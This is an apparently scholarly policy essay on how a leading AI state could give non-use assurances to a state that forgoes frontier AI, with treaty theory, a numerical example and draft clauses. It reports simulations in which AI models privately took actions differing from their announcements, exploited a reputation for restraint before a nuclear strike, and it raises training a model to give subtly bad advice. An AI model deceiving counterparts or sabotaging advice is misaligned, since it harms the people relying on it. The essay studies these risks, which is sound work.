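Everybody can see when a state goes from holding a warhead to using it, but an agency that can break a cipher may be able to do so inside its own building, on messages it recorded years ago, without touching anything in the recipient's country. Nothing public indicates that the US government has used the new weaknesses this way, but the companies have not said whether they would allow it, and a recipient would still have to wonder whether it was happening.

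Banning the search for such weaknesses would hurt defenders, just as a ban on looking for software flaws would, and it might not protect the recipient. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A duty to warn would help more. The US government knew about the weaknesses before other countries did, but outsiders cannot tell how long before, because the companies are not publishing exact dates. Its public call on 2 December to move to the newer standards reached every country at once. Another government might quietly warn only its own ministries and let the recipient keep trusting a weak cipher. The assurer could promise to tell the recipient which systems to replace as soon as it starts replacing its own, without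 explaining how to break them.

### How good AI is at strategy

Intelligence agencies use some of what they collect to predict what foreign leaders will do. The Star describes a CIA chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) covers military planning software that drafts options for a commander.

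*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of military planning. It gave twenty models the first job of a planning staff, which is to read everything about a crisis and define the problem before anyone suggests a solution. Each of the ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs, and the best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58% for points a single document stated outright, but 33% for judgements a planner had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions.

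These low scores may partly reflect the 3,000-word cap on each brief, and the researchers did not test any human planners, who might also miss a great deal. A staff that can get a draft of this quality in minutes can request a hundred and have officers fill the gaps.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested AI models' strategy against an opponent by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in all. Newer models have since overtaken these three. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and then privately chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it usually went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear.

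The models often predicted each other well, but sometimes failed when accuracy mattered most. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, and it won all six of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won only two of six. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 ended the game with a nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

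Payne's games show that AI models can build a reputation and then exploit it, which is a large part of strategy. But the models played only each other, under one researcher's rules, so the games don't show that AI could outwit a competent foreign ministry.

The advice can also be erratic. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the framing, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they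 reasoned in Japanese.

### Whether advice should count as use

A state that receives the assurance has reason to fear that AI will give the assuring state either brilliant or reckless advice. The argument for including planning in the assurance rests mostly on the fear of brilliant advice.

If the two states were negotiating over a shared river, the assurer could use AI to simulate the talks with the recipient's negotiators ten thousand times. The simulations might show that they would accept a third of the water if the offer came a week before an election in a drought. If they then accepted that offer, the recipient's farmers would live with the result for fifty years. Nobody would have hacked, threatened or deceived anyone, but the recipient would have lost more than it would from a day without electricity, partly because it had given up the technology that might have warned it.

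Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that power increasingly comes from structuring an opponent's choices so that its behaviour becomes predictable and it cannot adapt. If that is right, a state that had promised restraint in fighting could settle a conflict before the fighting starts, and its promise would apply too late. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines governments' AI agents trading dozens of moves a day while leaders are afraid to step in. He based this on a small number of trials with three chatbots and calls the evidence anecdotal.

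Three objections to including planning are together decisive. The first is that using AI for planning leaves no trace outside the assurer's offices. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. It would be even harder to find out whether a general consulted a model at all. A company that supplies the model might notice such use, and might even refuse to allow it. In the MA-Bench tests, for one of the ten crises, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote. But an army that runs its own copy of a model can do so without the filter.

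Planning also does no harm by itself. In 1930 the United States approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain that included invading Canada. It stayed on file for decades and was never carried out. The same is true of most war plans, and if each one counted as a breach of a promise, states with no hostile intentions would break that promise all the time.

Finally, the assurer can't defend itself without planning. To prepare for an attack by some other power, its staff must estimate what every neighbour would do, including the recipient. Diplomats also need to understand the other side to find a compromise. A ban would stop the assurer from using AI to look for a division of the river that both countries could accept.

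The recipient's fear of being outplayed is still reasonable, but the remedy is to get a good AI adviser of its own. An advantage in planning is relative, so better advice for the recipient helps it as much as worse advice for the assurer would. The recipient could ask for such an adviser in a supply guarantee, but it should not rely only on the assurer's model, because the assurer could have trained it to give slightly bad advice about the river. An open model from another country would be a useful check.

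### Forbidding only what comes next

Drafters could leave both collection and planning unrestricted and forbid the harmful acts they help prepare. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) takes a similar approach to hacking. It accepts political espionage as normal and lists seven "red flags" that should bring a firm response, including physical injury, interference in domestic politics and planting code to disrupt civilian services later. Stealing a leader's medical records might not deserve such a response, but publishing them to bring the leader down would.

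A rule that allows intelligence collection but prohibits using it to cause harm works well when the harmful act is visible. An assurer may learn that a minister has gambling debts, but it breaks its promise if it uses them to blackmail the minister. It may study the recipient's power grid, but not switch it off. In both cases the recipient can point to something that happened to it, so nobody has to search an intelligence agency's files.

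The line between preparing and acting works less well when the spying itself puts the assurer in a position to do harm. Costa Rica has argued that malware remains a threat for as long as it stays in a system. The line therefore needs exceptions for places where a spy could do serious damage, such as the ban on entering the systems that run power, water, transport and hospitals. As a rule of thumb, preparation is unrestricted while it happens on the assurer's own premises, but needs a closer look once it touches the recipient's equipment.

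Forbidding only the final hostile act leaves two gaps. The first is hard bargaining, such as the river treaty, which breaks no rule because it is not a hostile act. The recipient has to accept that loss or find better advice. The second gap is more dangerous. The rule protects a recipient only if it can still respond after the act begins, as it can by restoring power after a blackout or expelling diplomats after a blackmail attempt. If AI helps the assurer plan a strike that destroys all the recipient's missile launchers in an hour, the breach will be obvious, but the recipient will have little left to respond with. A country in that position should spend more effort on hiding its launchers than on the wording of a clause about planning.

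## How the breadth of an assurance affects willingness to give it

A recipient would like its assurance to cover all six kinds of act. An assurer would like to promise as little as possible, and it will refuse altogether if it would lose more by making the promises than it gains from the recipient giving up frontier AI. How many acts an assurance can cover before the assurer refuses depends on which acts they are. A promise not to black out cities is worth a lot to a recipient, and a peaceful assurer loses little by making it. An assurer would give up a great deal by promising not to use AI for planning, yet the recipient would gain almost nothing because nobody outside could check whether the promise was kept.

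### What researchers have proposed

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of guarantee that a leading AI state could offer to states that fear it. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop the leader from getting too far ahead. The leader might accept caps on the size of its models, share its best systems, or let rivals veto new training runs. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader get as far ahead as it liked, as long as it did not threaten other states' independence, above all by making their nuclear deterrents useless. Aarne and Petrie call balance-of-power guarantees "a big ask", since most of them mean giving up a very significant technological advantage. They expect leading states to strongly prefer sovereignty guarantees, if those states can make them believable.

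A non-use assurance is closer to a sovereignty guarantee, because the assurer goes on developing AI, so it has the same drawback for the weaker side. Aarne and Petrie point out that a lagging state can ask the leader to renounce dangerous technologies that are foreseeable today, but by the time unforeseen ones appear, the lagging state will be far behind and in a poor position to bargain. It may prefer to use its military and economic leverage early and hold out for a balance of power. The recipient of a non-use assurance has even more reason to worry, since it has agreed to fall behind. It should expect the list of what the assurer renounces never to grow, unless the agreement provides for additions.

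Patell and Guest discuss the narrowest published promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They answer the complaint that this is a needless concession to adversaries by arguing that a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting so far ahead, and that such a war would do great harm to Americans even if they won. The promise also doesn't have to remove all fear. Rivals can't be sure that AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage, so reassuring them somewhat might be enough to prevent an attack.

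Even this narrow aim can require a wide ban. Patell and Guest consider building the promise into AI systems, so that they could not or would not help to destroy another state. But a model that refuses to plan such an attack may still help to invent the weapon for it. The restriction would have to cover any research that might lead to a dangerous technology, and they warn that this could block too much useful science to be acceptable. Drafters can avoid this problem by prohibiting the hostile act instead of restricting what AI may work on, but the weapon then still gets built.

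In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a promise about a single act. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, for example by sabotaging data centres. He offers this as an alternative to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which each power deters the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects. Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out such a threat without nuclear weapons, and he thinks it would keep both on a hair trigger. He expects his pledges to give later measures something to build on, not to settle the matter.

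Mazarr's pledge suits two states that both keep their AI programmes. It would protect nothing in a recipient state that has no frontier programme, and the assurer might want the right to disable a secret training run there. For a non-use assurance, the useful part of his idea is its sequence, in which two governments that distrust each other start with one clear commitment and add to it.

Lonergan would start with less, with confidence-building measures such as the US-China dialogue of September 2026. Rivals can accept these measures while they compete, because the measures don't change the balance of power and both governments worry about miscalculation. China acknowledged in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic misjudgement and escalation. An assurer gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a measure such as a telephone line, but a state could not reasonably give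 up frontier AI in return for so little.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Some critics think that the whole approach is wrong. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, object to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They call this a "category error", since AI is a general-purpose technology and states really compete over chips, factories, energy and talent. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (A closing note discloses that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

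The objection about verification is right for limits on possession. But a non-use assurance doesn't require anyone to count models, and a city can tell that its power is out without knowing what software anyone owns. The objection is stronger against a broad assurance that covers ordinary analysis and planning as well as blackouts, because the recipient would need to know what the model was doing at a given time.

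Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold the United States to its word. Although they don't discuss it, this implies that a government planning to cheat can accept any list of prohibited acts, because extra clauses restrict only a government that intends to comply. A recipient should therefore be suspicious of an assurer that readily agrees to stop spying.

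### Breadth, depth and visible acts

An assurer can sometimes add an act to the list without giving anything up. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If an assurer does not intend to use AI to poison the recipient's reservoirs, promising not to do so makes the assurance broader but no deeper.

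Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They suspected that most treaties ask for very little. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972, for example, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. Downs and colleagues suggest that a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may likewise make no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

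A model of tariff treaties shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two states each start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts these by 5% will hold if each side would respond to cheating by suspending it for two periods. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the suspension has to be longer. Even the threat of ending the treaty forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

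The obvious punishment for breaking an AI assurance is for the recipient to resume frontier development, but this punishment gets weaker with every year that the recipient has paused. An assurance that is barely enforceable when the parties sign it may therefore be too deep to enforce five years later. This is a reason to list only acts that the assurer won't be strongly tempted to commit, or to choose punishments that don't depend on the recipient's own AI.

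The historical evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic nuclear arms required deeper cuts without any provision for enforcement. They doubt these are fair tests, because the Soviet Union was changing or collapsing at the time and would probably have cut its forces anyway.

Whether outsiders can see an act also matters. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. States have limited long-range missiles, which are conspicuous and have few uses. They have reached hardly any agreements on drones, cyber weapons or satellites, whose military and civilian versions look alike and are widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because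 inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose too many other secrets. In the late 1970s, for instance, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

General-purpose AI fits the description of the dead zone, so a ban on having it would face the same trouble. A promise about conduct can sometimes avoid that trouble by covering less. Vaynman and Volpe's example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which restricted only the most observable use of chemical and biological weapons, their use on the battlefield. Negotiators also narrowed a ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check the ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required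 inspectors, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

There is also a case for simple rules. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1984) advised people who want to control their own behaviour to use "bright lines and clear definitions", to prefer qualitative limits to quantitative ones, and to permit no exceptions. He was writing about personal problems such as procrastination, but a government that has to restrain its own agencies is in a similar position. An official who wants to break a rule of "no entry without the operator's consent" has to ask for permission to break it, but under a rule of "no serious damage" the same official can propose an operation slightly more harmful than last year's and call it moderate.

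### When there are several recipients

An assurer might want to make this bargain with many states. Political scientists often expect a treaty with more members to require less of each, but Gilligan (2004) shows in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this depends on an assumption. He uses "broader" to mean having more members, not forbidding more acts.

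In the model that he criticises, eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on one limit for everybody. If all eleven join, the sixth state, in the middle, gets the limit it prefers. If only the five most willing join, the third state gets the limit it prefers, which is much stricter. A larger membership therefore means a weaker treaty, but only because there is a single limit. When each state can have its own, as under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, admitting a reluctant state doesn't weaken what the others do.

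Gilligan also distinguishes policies that a state can aim at particular countries from those that it can't. A government can charge different tariffs on goods from different countries, but it has only one stock of biological weapons. Most duties in a non-use assurance can vary by recipient, as tariffs do. An assurer can promise one recipient never to send autonomous weapons over its territory and promise another only to leave its power grid alone. A few duties can't vary this way. If the assurer reports a software flaw to the manufacturer, every country that uses the software benefits.

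Separate agreements also have drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that bilateral deals can fit each state's circumstances but require more negotiation. A recipient with a short list will also find out about its neighbour's longer one and ask for the same. A reasonable compromise is a short common text with a separate annex for each recipient.

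### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how these considerations combine. Suppose a recipient and an assurer each value every promise in the same arbitrary units. The recipient takes what the promise would be worth if it were certain to be kept, and multiplies that by its confidence that the promise will prevent the act. The assurer considers what it would lose by keeping the promise.

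| The assurer promises not to | Worth if certain | Confidence | Worth after doubt | Cost to assurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack infrastructure | 8 | 70% | 5.6 | 2 |
| use autonomous force | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 2 |
| interfere in elections | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| cut off access to AI | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 3 |
| spy with AI | 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 6 |
| plan with AI | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 8 |

Confidence is highest for the access promise, because the recipient would notice a cut-off immediately, and lowest for planning, because the recipient would not notice a breach. The access promise belongs in a separate supply guarantee, but it appears here because the same gain has to justify what the assurer gives up under both agreements.

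Suppose the assurer gains 7 if the recipient gives up frontier AI. The assurer will agree to any set of promises from which it loses less than 7 in total. The recipient will accept any set worth at least as much to it as what it gives up.

A recipient that needs promises worth at least 10 to it can get a deal. The promises on infrastructure, autonomous force and elections are worth 11.2 to the recipient, and the assurer gives up 5.5 by making them, so both sides gain. No set in the table reaches 10 while requiring the assurer to give up less.

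If the recipient needs assurances worth 13, the same three promises are not enough, because they are worth only 11.2 to it. The only way to reach 13 is to add the promise on access, which raises the total to 14.4. But the assurer would then lose 8.5 by making the four promises, which is more than it gains. The two governments would fail to agree even though they differ only over the promise on access.

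Adding spying and planning to the assurance would not help either recipient. Together, the two promises are worth 0.4 to the recipient, while the assurer would lose 14 by giving them. Distrust is only part of the reason. Even if the recipient were certain that the assurer would keep both promises, they would be worth 11 to it, which is still less than the assurer's loss. An assurer that stood to gain three times as much from the deal would also refuse the full list of six, because it would lose 22.5 by agreeing to it.

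The conclusion about the fourth promise is much less secure. If the assurer gained 9 instead of 7, it would accept all four. Real governments could easily misjudge their gains by that much.

The assurer could also satisfy the recipient that needs 13 without lengthening the list. If the recipient's confidence in each of the first three promises rose by ten percentage points, they would be worth exactly 13, and the assurer would still have a margin of 1.5 for earning that confidence. That might not be enough, since each additional measure of assurance may, Daley argues, expose valuable secrets. The assurer could instead make up the missing 1.8 with something like computing time for the recipient's hospitals, if it lost less than 1.5 by doing so.

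### What the numbers leave out

Some of the promises are worth more together, although the table treats each as if it had a fixed value. The ban on autonomous weapons still allows missile strikes planned with AI, so it would be worth more alongside a general promise not to attack. A ban on election interference protects a country better if the assurer also can't threaten to cut off its electricity on polling day.

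A promise that the assurer is likely to break can also lower the value of the others. Suppose the assurance includes a promise not to spy, and the recipient soon learns from a leak that the spying never stopped. If the leak lowers its confidence in each of the first three promises by five points, the recipient loses 0.9, three times what the promise on spying was worth. A broader assurance can therefore be worth less to the recipient than a narrower one.

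Neither government knows the other's numbers, and both have reasons to mislead. The recipient that needs 10 will be tempted to say it needs 13. The assurer may believe it and walk away from a deal both sides wanted, or may dismiss a truthful demand as a bluff.

How much a government loses by giving an assurance also depends on who is in office and which part of the government is judging the loss. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues for an American foreign policy that relies less on military force and more on trade, and a government that agreed would probably lose little by giving up autonomous strikes. Within any government, the spy agency bears most of the loss from a promise on spying, while the benefit of having one fewer AI rival is spread across the whole country, so the agency will fight harder against the promise than others will fight for it.

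A recipient can need less from an assurance if it becomes harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress. Smaller countries could apply the same idea to their power grids. A recipient whose engineers can run the grid by hand has less to fear from giving up AI, and it might accept 11 instead of the 13 it needed before.

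Finally, all the numbers will change. The assurer may be more tempted to break its promises as its lead grows, and it is an open question whether it would keep any promise if that lead became decisive.

### Three draft clauses

The table corresponds roughly to three clauses that a negotiator might propose.

A narrow clause covers only infrastructure:

> The assurer shall not, by any cyber means, damage or interrupt the recipient's electricity, water, transport or hospital services.

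A middle clause adds other acts that the recipient has a fair chance of noticing:

> The assurer shall not:
> (a) by any cyber means, damage or interrupt the recipient's electricity, water, transport or hospital services, or use AI to enter, without the operator's consent, the systems that run them;
> (b) use on the recipient's territory any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action;
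> (c) by any means alter the recipient's voter rolls or vote counts, or mislead its voters about when, where or how to vote.

A broad clause tries to cover everything:

> The assurer shall not use AI, directly or indirectly, to harm the recipient's security, economy, political stability or other interests.

Suppose three things happen in one month. The recipient's engineers find dormant code in a water company's control system, along with records showing that an AI agent of the assurer's army put it there. A leaked memo reveals that the assurer's trade ministry used AI to prepare for tariff talks with the recipient. A state-owned carmaker from the assurer's country uses AI to design its cars and takes a tenth of the recipient's market.

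The assurer has kept the narrow clause, because the water has not stopped flowing. It has broken the middle clause once, by entering the control system, and the recipient can say exactly which words it broke. Under the broad clause, the recipient could complain about all three, but its complaint about the water company would then compete for attention with an argument about cars, which the assurer would much prefer to discuss.

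An assurer could accept the narrow clause almost at once, and might even declare it without asking for anything in return. In the example this clause is worth only 5.6, so neither recipient would give up frontier AI for it. The middle clause satisfies the recipient that needs 10. Under it, the assurer's generals lose a type of weapon and its intelligence agencies lose access to some networks, but ordinary diplomacy, espionage and trade can continue.

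The broad clause would probably work the worst, although it looks the most generous. An honest assurer would refuse to sign it. An assurer that did sign would be in breach within a day, as soon as an analyst used a model to summarise the recipient's budget. Either the recipient would then have a permanent excuse to leave the agreement, which would make the deal worth less to the assurer, or both governments would get used to ignoring breaches, including serious ones.

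A broad clause comes closer to what the recipient fears. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in deciding when states should relax limits on AI development. A condition that accurately reflects the danger tends to be hard to verify, while an easily verified one, such as a date, may have little to do with the danger. Likewise, "harm to the recipient's interests" reflects the danger accurately, while "entry without the operator's consent" can be verified. A state that has given up its main means of self-help needs the verifiable wording more than the accurate one.

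### Making a longer list acceptable

Drafters can put promises in tiers, with different consequences for breaking them. If the only response to a breach is to end the agreement, the recipient will overlook small violations, and the assurer will know it. With tiers, if the assurer blacked out a city, the recipient would be free to resume frontier development at once and bring in help from a third country. Election interference might cost the assurer a deposit held by a neutral bank. The lowest tier could cover acts that the assurer won't renounce but will discuss, such as bulk surveillance of ordinary citizens, and the assurer would only have to answer questions about them. The confidence-building measures that Lonergan favours would fit there.

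Downs and colleagues say that a penalty must leave the cheat with a loss at least as large as its gain, whether or not this matches the harm to the victim. If swinging a referendum would win the assurer a naval base, the deposit has to be worth more than the base.

The recipient's concessions can also come in tiers. Suppose the recipient that needs 13 keeps the right to train models a year behind the frontier. It might then need only 11, and the assurer's gain might fall from 7 to 6. The first three promises would then be enough for both, since they are worth 11.2 to the recipient and the assurer loses 5.5 by making them.

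Listed exceptions reduce the burden of a promise without removing the promise. In the example, the assurer is reluctant to promise never to cut off access to AI, partly because it may need to shut down a model that is breaking into other people's systems. An exception for such emergencies might lower the promise's burden on the assurer from 3 to 1.2 and its worth to the recipient from 3.2 to 2.4. All four promises together would then have a worth of 13.6 and a burden of 6.7, so the recipient that needed 13 would accept the deal.

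An exception to an assurance does less harm if the parties write it in advance and tie it to a fact that both can check. Allowing one seems to go against Schelling's advice to permit no exceptions, but the danger he had in mind is that people excuse themselves when temptation comes. The parties could, for example, agree that the assurer may suspend a model if it suspends the same model for its own citizens. An exception that allowed suspension whenever the assurer's security required it would not qualify, because the assurer alone would decide when it applied.

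Agreed understandings can raise the recipient's confidence without adding to the acts the assurance covers. ENMOD's negotiators used them to define its threshold of harm. The drafters of an AI assurance could use them to work through twenty or thirty ordinary cases, such as a security test that crashes a hospital's server or a drone that strays across the border after losing its signal. Officials would then find out during the talks where they disagreed. The assurer might also be more willing to sign if it knew that its routine work would not count as a breach.

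Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider it too simple to suppose that treaties must be either deep or widely joined, because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. An assurer that won't extend its assurance to more acts may still agree to define the covered acts more precisely.

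Periodic review lets the parties begin with a short list, but it poses a particular risk in a non-use assurance, because the recipient would come to each review weaker than before. If the promises lapsed unless both sides renewed them, the assurer could demand a shorter list every time. Finke, who studied agreements to limit AI development, also warns that an expiry date gives interested groups a target for their lobbying and developers time to prepare for a rush. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits.

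The promises should therefore stay in force until both governments agree to change them. Reviews could update the understandings every year or two, and add acts once the assurer had kept the existing promises for an agreed time. The assurer will reasonably want a way out of a commitment with no end date. For limits on development, Finke suggests allowing withdrawal at four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest data-centre construction so far has taken. About seven in ten of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements are longer than that. Four months would be much too short for a recipient that needed years to rebuild an AI industry.

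### Whether to leave the wording vague on purpose

Negotiators who can't agree on a list sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" the position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, without saying whether it agreed. The wording has annoyed people on all sides since, but it let two hostile governments start working together.

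Vague wording has advantages in an AI assurance. It can cover acts that nobody has thought of yet. It may also lead a cautious assurer to avoid borderline acts, because its lawyers can't tell exactly which acts are covered. And it can allow an agreement where precise wording would prevent one. In the numerical example, both sides would sign if the recipient that needs 13 read a vague clause as covering all four acts, worth 14.4, while the assurer read it as covering three and so expected to give up 5.5.

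The two states would find out that they read the assurance differently when the assurer first cut off a supply of AI, perhaps six years later. By then the recipient would have missed six years of development that it couldn't get back, while the assurer could stop keeping its side of the bargain overnight. The Shanghai Communiqué was safer because neither government gave up anything irreplaceable based on its reading of one word. The assurer would also hold most of the evidence and power in a dispute over meaning, so its reading would usually prevail.

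Precise wording would not stop a state determined to cheat. The great powers' 1922 Washington naval treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, and Downs and colleagues agree that this caused trouble over Japan's Pacific islands. But the treaty's limits on ships were clear, and states broke those too. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American ones came closer to 36,000. The 2015 pledge on trade secrets was so vague that outsiders could not tell whether some thefts were breaches. A clear limit at least lets the victim show that somebody exceeded it.

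Vague language is most useful where little depends on it. The lowest tier of an assurance could oblige the two governments to consult about any other use of AI that either considers hostile. The recipient could raise the river talks, the bulk surveillance or something nobody had imagined at signing, and the assurer would have to send someone to answer. Disagreement about what "hostile" meant would not break the agreement, because the only duty would be to consult. Drafters need to define as clearly as possible the acts that would free the recipient to resume frontier development.
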